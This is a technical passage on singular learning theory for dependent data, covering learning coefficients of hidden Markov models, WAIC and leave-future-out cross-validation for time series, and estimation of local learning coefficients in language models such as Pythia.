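Three quantities determine the excess loss near this set. The long-run average of the hidden mean is m = (qγ1 + pγ2)/(p+q), its variance is v = pq(γ1−γ2)²/(p+q)², and the correlation between consecutive hidden states is c = 1 − p − q. For small m and v,

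K ≈ m²/2 + (v²/4) · (1+c²)/(1−c²).

The first term is the loss due to a wrong average. The second combines two errors. The model overestimates the spread of each reading, and it predicts later readings from earlier ones, even though the earlier ones carry no information about them.

Since v is proportional to δ², where δ = γ1 − γ2, the condition K ≤ ε allows m up to order ε^(1/2) and δ up to order ε^(1/4). The volume V(ε) is therefore of order ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4 with multiplicity 1, as long as the prior keeps p and q away from 0 and 1. This λ is smaller than half the number of parameters, which is 2.

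### A loss that depends on the whole past

For a chain with visible states, K(w) is a weighted sum of finitely many one-step losses. When the states are hidden, the best forecast of the next reading uses every earlier one. We compute the probability of each hidden state given those earlier readings, and then the distribution of the next reading. K(w) is the limit of this forecast's expected excess loss as the history grows.

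This makes it harder to show that K is analytic, as Watanabe's theorems require. For any fixed length of history, the expected loss is analytic under mild conditions, but its limit as the history grows can still have a kink.

When p = q = 0 in the two-state normal model, the hidden chain stays in its starting state. If each state has starting probability 1/2, then after many readings the forecast relies almost entirely on the mean closer to 0, so K = min(γ1², γ2²)/2. This function has a kink where |γ1| = |γ2|.

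The size of the loss also changes sharply near the frozen chains. With means of 0.05 and −0.05, K is 0.00125 if the chain is frozen and about 0.0000016 if p = q = 1/2. The factor (1+c²)/(1−c²) in the approximation is 1 at p = q = 1/2 and about 50 at p = q = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p and q approach 0. The approximation fails when δ² is not small compared with p + q.

When every transition probability is positive, the influence of the past decays exponentially. *Analyticity of Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Chains* (Guangyue Han and Brian Marcus, 2006) uses this to prove that, for finite alphabets, the entropy rate is an analytic function of the chain's parameters. The entropy rate is the true model's loss per symbol on its own data. K also involves a wrong model's loss on those data, so the theorem does not cover K directly, though the same exponential decay should make K analytic.

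### Strings or symbols

*Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2003) applied Watanabe's algebraic method to these models. Stochastic complexity is another name for free energy. According to Kazuho Watanabe's *An alternative view of variational Bayes and asymptotic approximations of free energy* (2011), the 2003 paper and its 2005 successor showed that the expected free energy exceeds that of the true distribution by at most ν log n plus a constant. These results assume that the model contains the true distribution.

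The coefficient ν is calculated as if the hidden path were observed. The complete-data loss is never smaller than K, so its learning coefficient is an upper bound on λ.

A calculation with empty extra states shows the kind of bound this gives. Suppose the true number of states is k0 and each row of the transition matrix has a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for probabilities that add up to one. Its density is proportional to a product of powers u_j^(α_j−1), where the numbers α_j are called weights. Here all the weights equal α, and the prior is uniform when α = 1.

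If the path is visible, small errors in the k0(k0−1+d) parameters of the true states cost roughly their square, and each such parameter contributes 1/2 to ν. A small probability u of moving from a true state into an extra one costs about u itself and contributes α. Altogether

ν = k0(k0−1+d)/2 + αk0(k−k0).

In the two-state normal model with uniform rows, ν = 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This is less than the 2 obtained by counting parameters. It is twice the actual value of 3/4 because some errors can be detected when the paths are visible but not from the readings alone.

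Whether these bounds apply to dependent samples depends on what n counts. Yamazaki (2009), in *On the likelihood function of HMMs for a long data sequence*, distinguishes two kinds of training data, a large set of sequences and a single, infinitely long one. Algebraic geometry gives the generalisation ability for the first kind, but no theoretical analysis of the second existed at the time. The n in the earlier papers must therefore count sequences. A thousand sequences of 50 symbols each give n = 1000, and each sequence is a single observation in the ordinary i.i.d. theory, however strongly its symbols depend on each other.

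The same reading applies to *Stochastic complexity of variational Bayesian hidden Markov models* (Hosino, Watanabe and Watanabe, 2005). Variational Bayes approximates the posterior by treating the hidden path and the parameters as independent, which gives an upper bound on the free energy. Hosino and colleagues derived the asymptotic form of this bound and found that under some priors it is much smaller than the free energy of an identifiable model. Kazuho Watanabe, a co-author, later placed this result in the same i.i.d. framework and noted that the variational coefficient equals ν in most cases.

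The upper bound, however, does extend to one long string. It uses Jensen's inequality and the expected complete-data loss. Over n steps of a stationary chain, that loss is n times the loss of one step, plus a term for the starting state. The expected penalty is therefore still at most ν log n when n is the number of symbols. In the two-state normal model, applying Jensen's inequality to the loss on the readings alone improves the bound to ¾ log n. At n = 10,000 this is 6.9, while (4/2) log n is 18.4.

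*An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (Zwiernik, 2010) gives exact coefficients of log N for "general Markov models", which here means trees whose inner nodes are hidden and whose leaves are observed binary variables. A tree with one hidden cause and three observed symptoms has seven parameters, but if the symptoms are all uncorrelated, the coefficient is 2 instead of 7/2. N counts independent copies of the whole tree, such as separate patients, so the theorem doesn't apply to a hidden Markov model observed as one growing sequence.

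### Chains that almost never switch

A matching lower bound for one long sequence must account for chains that almost never switch states. For example, the data might be 10,000 independent standard normal readings, and the model might have two states with means 0 and 5 and p = q = 0.000001. A chain that starts in state 1 stays there for the whole record with probability 99%. If both starting states are equally likely, the model's likelihood is about half that of the truth, so its log-likelihood is only about 0.7 lower.

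In the long run, though, this chain spends half its time in state 2, so its stationary distribution for a single reading is an equal mixture of normals centred at 0 and 5, which is badly wrong. The fitted chain is nearly non-ergodic even though the data are ergodic, and one record of 10,000 readings gives almost no evidence against it.

Gassiat and Rousseau show how the prior can prevent such parameters from dominating the posterior. They compare the model's stationary distribution for a fixed number of consecutive readings with the true one. The distance between them is the integral of the absolute difference between their densities, which ranges from 0 to 2. A second quantity, ρ_θ − 1, measures how quickly the hidden chain's current state loses its influence on later states. For two states, it is the smaller of p + q and 2 − (p + q), so it is near zero when the chain almost never switches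 or almost always does.

Their Theorem 1 has three parts. In the first, the rows have a Dirichlet-type prior with any positive weights, and the posterior concentrates on parameters for which

distance × (ρ_θ − 1) ≤ C√(log n / n),

where C is a constant. This bound allows the nearly frozen chain above, because its ρ_θ − 1 is 0.000002 and can offset a large distance.

The second part removes that factor if the Dirichlet weights for a row have a sum ᾱ larger than D = k(k−1+d), the total number of parameters. The distance itself is then at most of order

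n^(−(ᾱ−D)/(2ᾱ)) log n.

The third part uses a prior that falls off like exp(−C/u) as a transition probability u goes to zero. This prior gives nearly frozen chains so little probability that the distance shrinks like n^(−1/2), up to a factor of (log n)^(3/2).

For example, let k = 2 and d = 1, so D = 4, and let both entries of each row have weight 4, so ᾱ = 8. The prior probability that p and q are both below u is then of order u⁴ · u⁴ = u⁸. The ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood of the truth is at least of order n^(−D/2) = n^(−2). The posterior probability that both are below u is therefore at most about u⁸n², which tends to zero if u shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). For the remaining parameters, ρ_θ − 1 is at least about n^(−1/4). Dividing n^(−1/2) by n^(−1/4) gives a distance of order n^(−1/4), up to a logarithm.

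At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four times. With uniform rows, the weights add up to only 2, and the second part of the theorem does not apply.

The learning coefficient enters this argument through the bound on the marginal likelihood. The exponent 2 is half the number of parameters, but for independent normal data the Jensen bound allows 3/4 in its place. The same steps then improve the rate from n^(−1/4) to about n^(−0.41).

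Gassiat and Rousseau also use their theorem to estimate the number of states. They discard states that the chain rarely visits, group the others by their emission parameters, and count the groups. Under the conditions of the second or third part, and with suitable cut-offs, the posterior for this count concentrates on the true number.

### Two roles for the prior

For independent data from a mixture, Rousseau and Mengersen had already shown that the prior determines what happens to surplus components. Gassiat and Rousseau recount that the posterior merges surplus components with true ones if every Dirichlet weight exceeds d/2, and tends to empty them if the weights are small. The learning coefficient gives the same threshold in the simplest normal mixture. The coefficient is (1+α)/2 for an empty component with Dirichlet weight α and 3/4 for merged components, and these are equal at α = 1/2.

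In such a mixture, the prior selects among parameters that all predict nearly the right distribution. For a hidden Markov model, Gassiat and Rousseau's proof needs a condition on the prior even to show that the predicted distribution converges, because a chain that rarely changes state can fit the data and still have the wrong stationary distribution.

They describe the parameters themselves only for two fitted states and independent data. If the weights are large enough, the two states merge, and their emission parameters come within order n^(−1/4) of the true value. This agrees with the fourth-power term in K, since δ⁴ is of order 1/n when δ is of order n^(−1/4). The threshold for the weights is 3d/4 in their theorem but 3d/2 in a remark after it. They have no result for small weights and recommend large ones.

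Small weights can still work when combined with large ones. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (Van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues, 2016) proves that a suitable prior empties the surplus states while the chain stays ergodic. This prior puts a large weight on the same state or states in every row and a small weight on all others. For two fitted states and d = 1, weights of 6 and 0.1 satisfy the paper's condition. The chain is then likely to go to the favoured state next, whichever state it is in, so it is unlikely to get stuck in the other one.

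### The missing lower bound

Gassiat and Kéribin found that the same problem also affects the likelihood ratio. On independent data, the ratio of the best two-state model's likelihood to the best one-state model's grows without limit as n increases, even though the second state is unnecessary.

A rough calculation with normal data shows why. Suppose the chain starts in state 2 with probability 1/2, leaves it after about t steps and never returns. Set γ1 to 0 and γ2 to the average of the first t readings. If that average is z standard errors from 0, the log-likelihood rises by about z²/2, minus a smaller amount because the switching time is uncertain. We can choose t to make z large, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest z²/2 over n readings grows like log log n.

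In Watanabe's resolved coordinates, the largest gain in log-likelihood over the truth is ξ_n²/4. An unlimited gain therefore means that ξ_n is unbounded over the parameter space, but his proof requires a bound. No published theorem appears to show that the free energy still follows the usual formula, but it might, because it averages the likelihood over the prior and the parameters that produce these large gains occupy little volume.

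A prior that keeps every transition probability above some ε > 0 excludes nearly frozen chains. K should then be analytic, and since the model contains the truth, the martingale argument for visible chains should also apply. For one long sequence and such a prior, Chen, Fuh and Kao (2024) state in *Determine the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood* that the number of states with the highest marginal likelihood converges to the true number, and that each surplus state multiplies the marginal likelihood by a factor of order n^(−d/2) or smaller.

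That rate does not hold for the two-state normal model. Relative to the truth, the one-state model's marginal likelihood is of order n^(−1/2), so the theorem would imply that the two-state model's is at most of order n^(−1). But the Jensen bound shows that it is typically at least of order n^(−3/4). In their illustration of the proof, Chen and colleagues hold p and q fixed and apply a Gaussian approximation to γ1 and γ2. This approximation fails where the two means coincide, because moving them apart while preserving their weighted average changes K only at fourth order. If n^(−3/4) is the true order, their method would still choose one state here, but by a smaller margin.

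In their simulations, the marginal likelihood usually does better than the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each parameter by ½ log n. With three true states, 200 readings, moderate noise and a hidden chain that moves to every state with equal probability, the marginal likelihood selected the right number of states in 67% of runs, compared with 10% for the criterion. The criterion did better in a few other settings, including one with 2,000 readings.

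The generalisation loss on one long sequence is even less settled. Matsumoto and Watanabe simulated hidden Markov models and found that an ergodic version of the generalisation error falls in proportion to 1/n, as in the i.i.d. theory. However, the coefficient depended strongly on the time dependence of the true process, whereas dependence left it unchanged in the correct models with visible states. Slow switching could delay convergence and so distort coefficients estimated from finite records. Without an exact expansion for one long sequence, it is unclear whether λ itself changes.

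## Judging a time-series model by WAIC and cross-validation

Statisticians can estimate the generalisation loss from the data even when no formula gives it. For Bayesian models, they commonly use leave-one-out cross-validation or the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe designed to cover singular models too. The two estimates agree for independent samples, but for a time series the results depend on which observations one leaves out and which probabilities go into the formulas.

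### Two estimates that agree for independent samples

The training loss T_n is the average of −log p(X_i | X_1, …, X_n). It is too optimistic, because each X_i has already helped to shape the posterior that predicts it. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes X_i first:

C_n = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i | all samples except X_i).

WAIC keeps the training loss and adds a penalty,

W_n = T_n + (1/n) Σ V_w[log p(X_i|w)],

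where V_w is the variance over the posterior. The sum of these variances acts as an effective number of parameters. In a regular model that contains the truth, it tends to d.

Watanabe proved that for i.i.d. samples C_n and W_n differ only by order 1/n², even in singular models, under conditions like those of the free energy formula. Removing X_i from the posterior divides the likelihood by p(X_i|w), so the leave-one-out probability of X_i is 1/E_w[1/p(X_i|w)], where E_w is the posterior average. Its logarithm can be expanded in the posterior mean, variance and higher cumulants of log p(X_i|w). WAIC has the same expansion up to the third cumulant, and the fourth is of order 1/n². Both estimates therefore have the same expected value as G_n to leading order, L(w0) + λ/n, and both can be computed without knowing λ.

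WAIC and cross-validation are less reliable on a single data set. Watanabe showed that the excess of G_n over L(w0) and the excess of C_n over L_n(w0) add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms, so when one is unusually low, the other is unusually high. In the simulation with 200 noisy matrices, both estimates averaged 0.118, against a true excess loss of 0.117, but the typical error in one run was 0.049. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) add in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* that WAIC seems unreliable when the posterior variance for any single observation exceeds 0.4.

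### Deleting a day is not forecasting it

In the weather example with switching probability 0.1, a forecaster who knows that probability and saw a dry day yesterday gives today a 90% chance of being dry. If the forecaster instead predicts today from a complete record with only today deleted, they can use tomorrow's weather as well as yesterday's. If both days were dry, today was dry with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

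Averaged over all days, the forecaster's log loss is 0.325 and the loss after deletion is 0.179. More data will not close this gap, because it does not come from error in estimating the parameters. The gap also distorts comparisons between models. A model that treats days as independent fair coin tosses has a loss of 0.693 either way, so the chain's advantage is 0.51 per day under deletion but only 0.37 in forecasting.

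Later data also help estimate the parameters, which matters most when the series has a trend. If a model is fitted to data up to 1972 and then used to predict 1950, its parameters already reflect the trend after 1950.

One could delete a block of neighbours along with each observation. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari mention this method in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) for series whose dependence has a finite but unknown range. In the weather example, also deleting yesterday's observation would make the prediction harder than a one-day forecast.

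### Fixed inputs and independent outputs

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can disagree even when the outputs are independent. Watanabe considers a regression with fixed inputs x_1, …, x_n and outputs that are independent given those inputs. The relevant loss is the average loss on new outputs at the same inputs. Of the two methods, only WAIC estimates this loss, and the difference between them grows when one input strongly influences the fit.

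For example, take nine inputs equal to 1 and one equal to 9, with outputs equal to wx plus normal noise of variance 1, and a flat prior on the slope w. For a fresh output at x = 9, the expected excess loss over a forecaster who knows w is 0.32. Deleting the point at x = 9 raises the predictive variance there to 10, because the remaining inputs determine the slope poorly, and the expected excess loss rises to 1.15. WAIC's contribution from the same point averages 0.34.

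This result covers inputs that follow a planned or strongly patterned sequence, provided that the outputs don't affect later inputs. Most time-series models don't meet this condition, because today's output is part of tomorrow's input. Watanabe writes that evaluation methods for general dependent data are "not yet fully constructed", and cites leave-future-out cross-validation as one proposal.

### Leaving out the future

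Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, imitate forecasting directly. They fit the model to the first i observations, score its prediction of the next one, and repeat for every i from some minimum n_0 onward. The same scheme can score predictions several steps ahead. For one step, the total loss is

−Σ log p(x_(i+1) | x_1, …, x_i) = F_n − F_(n_0),

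with i running from n_0 to n − 1. With n_0 = 0, as they note, this is the free energy.

Leave-future-out cross-validation therefore measures performance over the whole learning history. If the excess loss after i observations is λ/i, the total excess is about λ log(n/n_0). With n = 200 and n_0 = 25, the average excess per forecast is 0.012λ, more than twice the 0.005λ expected after all 200 observations.

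Bürkner and colleagues give an example with 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron. Their model predicts each level from the previous four and has six parameters, including a mean and a noise variance. With at least 20 years of training data, the log scores of the 78 forecasts add up to −93.5. Leave-one-out gives −88.9, which they treat as an overestimate of forecasting performance. With λ = 3, the forecasts' smaller training sets alone would account for a gap of about 2.4, roughly half of the 4.6 they found.

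The exact method takes a lot of computation because it requires a new posterior for every forecast. Bürkner and colleagues reuse an old posterior by weighting its samples according to how well they predict the observations that have arrived since. They refit when a diagnostic shows that a few samples dominate the weights. The Lake Huron series needed three refits, and the approximate score was −93.6. In simulations with 200 observations, they refitted at no more than about 3% of the time points, and computation was roughly 25 to 100 times faster. The simulations always used the model that had generated the data, with polynomial trends and second-order autoregression, so they don't show how well the approximation works on singular posteriors.

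### A penalty with covariances

Kadhem (2026), in *On WAIC for Dependent Data*, tries to repair WAIC without refitting. The proposal, covariance-corrected WAIC, scores each observation by its one-step probability p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w). It replaces the sum of posterior variances with the posterior variance of the sum,

V_w[Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w)],

which adds the covariances between terms at different times. Kadhem argues that WAIC ignores these covariances and so penalises complexity too little.

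The supporting theorem assumes a stationary process whose dependence decays exponentially with the time gap, which excludes long-memory series. It also assumes an identifiable model whose posterior variance shrinks like 1/n in every direction, which excludes singular models.

In the main simulation, the data come from a hidden Markov model with two states, and the candidate models have two to five states. The corrected criterion selected two states in 93.3% of runs, compared with 40% for WAIC and 36.7% for leave-one-out cross-validation. Kadhem reports 100 data sets, but 93.3% of 100 is not a whole number, and all the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be with 30 runs. The candidates with more than two states are singular, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

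The covariances in the new criterion are taken over the posterior, so two terms that share an unknown parameter vary together even if the observations are independent given the parameters. This contradicts Kadhem's statement that the criterion reduces exactly to WAIC in that case because the covariances vanish.

Estimating the mean of a normal distribution shows this. Let the data be independent with variance 1, and put a flat prior on the mean w. The posterior is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1/n. Writing w = x̄ + u gives

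log p(x_i|w) = (x_i − x̄)u − u²/2 + a term without u.

The posterior variance of the log-likelihood of x_i is (x_i − x̄)²/n + 1/(2n²). Summing over i gives the sample variance plus 1/(2n), which tends to 1, the number of parameters.

If we add the log-likelihoods before taking the variance, the linear terms cancel because the deviations x_i − x̄ sum to zero, and only −nu²/2 remains. Since √n·u is standard normal, the variance is exactly 1/2 at every n. The covariances between different observations add up to about −1/2, so including them halves the penalty.

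In a regular, correct model with d parameters, WAIC's penalty tends to d and Kadhem's to d/2. Gelman and colleagues explain that the summed log-likelihood behaves like a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, so its variance is d/2. An older criterion therefore doubles this variance before using it as a parameter count. On average, the training loss is d/(2n) below L(w0) and the generalisation loss is d/(2n) above it. Divided by n, a penalty of d corrects for the full difference between the two losses, while d/2 only raises the training loss to L(w0) and omits the loss added by estimating the parameters.

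Kadhem's tables agree with this calculation. The two-state model has six parameters, not counting its starting state. Its average WAIC penalty is 5.98 and its corrected penalty is 3.62, although Kadhem's text says that the correction inflates the penalty.

The fit terms must explain why the new criterion selects small models more often than WAIC, because its penalty grows more slowly. Going from two states to three adds 1.4 to the new criterion's penalty and 2.1 to WAIC's. The reported values imply that the third state improves the fit by about 1.9 in WAIC but only 0.1 in the new criterion. Kadhem defines WAIC with p(x_t|w) and the new criterion with one-step probabilities, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the covariances.

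Two further pieces of evidence are weak. In Kadhem (2025), *Covariance-Corrected WAIC for Bayesian Sequential Data Models*, the new criterion outperforms WAIC by 85% to 60% even when the hidden states are nearly independent. This result is also hard to reconcile with the claimed reduction, though the fitted models still allow dependence. The 2026 paper adds a hold-out test on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, but the caption of its results table reads "Values are illustrative; actual results should be substituted."

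### Covariances between nearby times

To save computation, Kadhem also proposes a version that keeps only the covariances between nearby times, but this is a different criterion. In the normal example, the covariances between nearby observations contribute almost nothing at large n, so the penalty stays close to 1. In the two-state simulation, this version averages 5.31, much closer to WAIC's 5.98 than to the 3.62 it is meant to approximate.

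Including nearby covariances can help when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a first-order chain fitted to data with longer memory, the derivative of the log-likelihood had a long-run variance of 36 instead of 4. The curvature of the loss is 4, so estimating the loss on a fresh transition requires adding a penalty of 36/4 = 9 to the training loss. WAIC's penalty tends to 4/4 = 1, and the variance of the full sum is again 1/2.

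Keeping covariances up to ten steps apart gives about 8.1, and a wider band approaches 9 if it stays much shorter than the series. The full sum loses this information because the derivatives add up to zero at the best-fitting parameter. Predicting the next step of the same sequence requires a penalty of only 5, so we must still choose which loss to estimate, even with the right long-run variance.

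### One-step probabilities in a correct model

In the regular case, WAIC needs no covariance correction if the model is correct and both the training loss and the penalty use log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w) as the term for time t. By the martingale property, the derivative of this term has equal single-step and long-run variances, so the penalty tends to d under any dependence for which the usual limit theorems hold. WAIC then estimates the loss of a one-step forecast after n observations, including the d/(2n) from learning the parameters.

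WAIC estimates the loss averaged over the histories that the process typically produces. If rain follows a dry day with probability 0.1 and a wet day with probability 0.6, the best forecast has an expected loss of 0.33 after a dry day and 0.67 after a wet one. Even if today is wet, WAIC estimates the long-run average, 0.39, plus the extra loss from learning the probabilities from data.

Leave-one-out software can give almost the same number if it uses these one-step terms. Dividing the likelihood by one day's term removes that day's forecast from the fit, but the day's weather is still an input to the next forecast. The next day's weather therefore doesn't help infer the left-out day's weather, as it would if that day were truly deleted, although later days still inform the parameters.

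The i.i.d. theorem applies directly to the singular chain with switching probability r + ab, so WAIC's expected excess over the minimum loss for that chain is about 1/(2n). The argument for the λ/n law should extend to WAIC for other finite chains with visible states, but with the same gaps.

For hidden Markov models with surplus states, nobody has shown that WAIC's penalty converges on one long sequence, or that it accounts for the gap between training loss and forecasting loss. The obstacle is again chains that almost never switch states. If a singular model is also misspecified, the required penalty depends on the long-run covariance of the noise across the whole set of best parameters, and no general estimator of it appears to exist.

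## Language models trained on separate context windows

The theorems for one long dependent sequence have gaps, but a statistician can avoid those gaps by cutting the data into pieces and treating each piece as one observation. Yamazaki and Watanabe's early results on hidden Markov models treated each whole sequence as one observation. People who apply singular learning theory to language models treat each context window the same way.

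A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. With weights w, it gives a window of M tokens the probability

p(x_1, …, x_M | w) = p(x_1|w) · p(x_2 | x_1, w) ⋯ p(x_M | x_1, …, x_(M−1), w).

A language model computes the probability of a context window as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token. Each can depend on all the earlier tokens in the window, so the product can represent any kind of dependence within the window. For example, the probability of "Paris" can depend on the word "France" 500 tokens earlier. The data are still i.i.d. in Watanabe's sense if the windows are independent draws from one distribution q, because each window is a single observation.

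Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, write this with pairs. Each sample consists of a context x_i of k tokens and a continuation y_i of l tokens, the n pairs are i.i.d., and the empirical loss is

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w).

In practice, training sums −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w) over all positions in a window. Chen and Murfet point out that this sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole window, apart from a term for the first token that doesn't depend on w. Next-token training therefore fits a model of whole windows, and one can split a window into context and continuation at any position.

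Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had more reservations about this loss because its terms come from overlapping beginnings of the same text. They describe an alternative that picks a random length for each context and scores only one prediction. On a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples, the two losses gave the same ordering of training checkpoints and nearly equal complexity estimates at all but the last. For language, Chen and Murfet's observation that the average over positions is a log-likelihood divided by a constant resolves most of the concern, although the constant will matter for the temperature of the estimates.

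Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, call the i.i.d. assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. Their main theorem, on data compression, assumes that the data are i.i.d. and that the model contains the true distribution. It shows that some code then exceeds the ideal message length by the same penalty as in Watanabe's free energy formula, up to a bounded term. In an appendix, they extend this result to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, by treating each chunk of text that fills the maximum context window as one data point. They concede that internet text is not generated in independent chunks, but consider this a reasonable model of a data loader that feeds in the chunks independently.

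If the loader picks every window at random, with replacement, from a fixed corpus, the windows are i.i.d. whatever the corpus looks like. But the true distribution q is then the distribution of windows in that corpus, and a "fresh sample" is another window from it, possibly one the model has already trained on. Any conclusion about new text requires assuming that the corpus itself resembles an independent sample.

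The proof also gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes, because its constants depend on the smallest probability the model can give to an outcome. With 2,048 tokens per window and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^9623 possible windows, so this probability is at most one in 10^9623. The log of the resulting constant is over 22,000 and can enter the "bounded" term multiplied by λ, whereas log n is below 20 in the example that follows.

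### Windows or tokens as the sample size

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of language models for research on how models change with training and size. The models use windows of 2,048 tokens, and a full training run covers about 300 billion tokens, or 146 million windows. This gives log n ≈ 18.8 if n counts windows and 26.4 if it counts tokens, a difference of log 2048 ≈ 7.6.

The choice of unit doesn't affect λ or m. The excess loss per token is K(w)/M, and dividing K by a constant changes the volume V(ε) only by a constant factor as ε goes to zero. In the free energy,

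λ log n = λ log(nM) − λ log M.

The free energy of a given data set is the same whether we count windows or tokens, so changing the unit only moves λ log M between the leading term and the bounded remainder. Substituting the token count while keeping the old remainder overstates the free energy by λ log M. For λ = 300, the leading term is about 5,640 with windows and 7,930 with tokens. The two remainders therefore differ by about 2,290, so a bounded remainder can still be large.

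Whether counting windows or individual observations makes the remainder smaller depends on how much information a window contains. If the two-state chain with switching probability r + ab is cut into n separate windows of M days, each window contains M − 1 independent chances to switch. The likelihood is then that of n(M − 1) coin tosses, so it makes sense to count days. At M = 2,048, counting windows would leave ½ log 2047 ≈ 3.8 in the remainder. But if each window consists of one coin toss followed by 2,047 copies, and the model already knows that they are copies, a window contains only one toss worth of information, and counting windows is better. Text presumably lies between these extremes.

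The excess generalisation loss is λ/n per window, or λ/(nM) per token on average. For λ = 300 on the full Pythia run, that is 2 × 10^(−6) per window and 10^(−9) per token. Even with the regular value λ = d/2, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would have an excess loss of only 0.0115 per token.

Watanabe's λ/n refers to Bayesian prediction of a whole window, in which the posterior updates after every token, but a trained network usually keeps its weights fixed while processing a window. This difference doesn't matter at leading order if the model contains q, but it can matter a lot if the model is wrong. For example, suppose the first-order chain is fitted to data with longer memory, and the data are cut into long independent windows. The excess loss per window is 0.5/n if the posterior keeps updating, which is the case the i.i.d. theorem correctly describes, and about 4.5/n if the posterior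 stays fixed within the window.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, perturb the trained weights w* and measure how much the loss rises. They draw weights w from a density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

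and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*)).

A larger γ keeps the draws closer to w*. Lowering the inverse temperature β makes the sampling favor low-loss weights less strongly.

To see why this recovers λ, suppose the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, and ignore γ. If weights have density proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the excess loss, then K has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ at any temperature.

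Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which Watanabe derived from the free energy formula for i.i.d. samples. They drew the weights with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step down the loss gradient on a random batch of data and adds Gaussian noise. They found the estimates accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact coefficients are known.

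The sampling assumptions enter through L_n, which stands in for the population loss L. In Watanabe's resolved coordinates, set t = nβu^(2k). The exponent in the density becomes

−t + √(βt) · ξ_n(u),

so the sampling noise ξ_n is multiplied by √β. At β = 1 the noise acts in full. At β = 1/log n, with 146 million windows, the factor is 0.23.

On Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues fix nβ at 30. For the smaller models, they run four chains of 200 steps with 32 windows per batch, so the sampler uses at most 25,600 windows. Even if n counts only those windows, β is 0.0012, and the factor √β that multiplies ξ_n is about 0.03. If dependence between windows tripled ξ_n, the quantity being estimated would hardly change. At such a high temperature, that quantity depends on L_n being close to L and barely on whether the windows are independent. SGLD adds its own errors to the estimate.

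### What nβ = 30 means

Setting β = 1/log n would make nβ equal to n/log n, which is about 7.8 million for the windows of the full Pythia run, or 260,000 times the value 30. Urdshals and colleagues describe 1/log n as the only principled setting but too small for stable estimation. Their own β is even smaller, so they presumably mean that the temperature would be too low.

The difference in units widens the gap between the theoretical value of nβ and the one Urdshals and colleagues use. The window argument uses the loss summed over a window, whereas they describe L_n as the usual per-token cross-entropy, which is an average. Averaging divides the loss by M, which has the same effect on the density as dividing nβ by 2,048. Their nβ is therefore equivalent to about 0.015 for the summed loss. At this setting, the loss influences the sampler as much as 30 tokens of text would influence an ordinary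 posterior, compared with 16 billion tokens at the theoretical setting.

Other work uses similar values. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 for Pythia-6.9B. Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the batch size in n/log n, which gives 100/log 100 ≈ 22 for their language models. They explain that with the theoretical value, a large n forces the sampler to take tiny steps, and the gradient eventually overwhelms the noise the sampler needs to explore.

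This matters because the volume follows ε^λ only close to the optimum. Urdshals and colleagues obtain estimates in the hundreds. By the definition of λ̂, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that L_n rises by 3.3 on average, and an estimate of 300 means that it rises by 10. If L_n is a loss per token, these increases are very large, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8.

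Suppose a model has a trained loss of 2.5 per token, and the perturbation makes the model guess uniformly, which raises the loss by 8.3. Its estimate would be 30 × 8.3, or about 250. This number would also rise during training simply because the trained loss falls. Without the losses of the sampled weights, it is hard to tell whether the published estimates behave this way. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports something similar for Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions.

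The temperature also determines which directions in weight space count. For a quadratic loss whose curvatures in different directions are μ_1, μ_2, and so on, a formula that Ji and colleagues use gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

Urdshals and colleagues set γ = 300. A direction with curvature 10 then contributes 1/4, half the maximum, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005. At the theoretical temperature, a direction with curvature of about 2 × 10^(−8) would contribute half the maximum. An estimate of a few hundred for a model with billions of parameters therefore doesn't mean that only a few hundred directions affect its loss.

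Ji and colleagues computed such sums for the attention heads and feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B. At the upper end of the range they tested, a hundredfold increase in inverse temperature raised the result about 16-fold. The result showed no sign of levelling off, as a converged estimate of λ would have.

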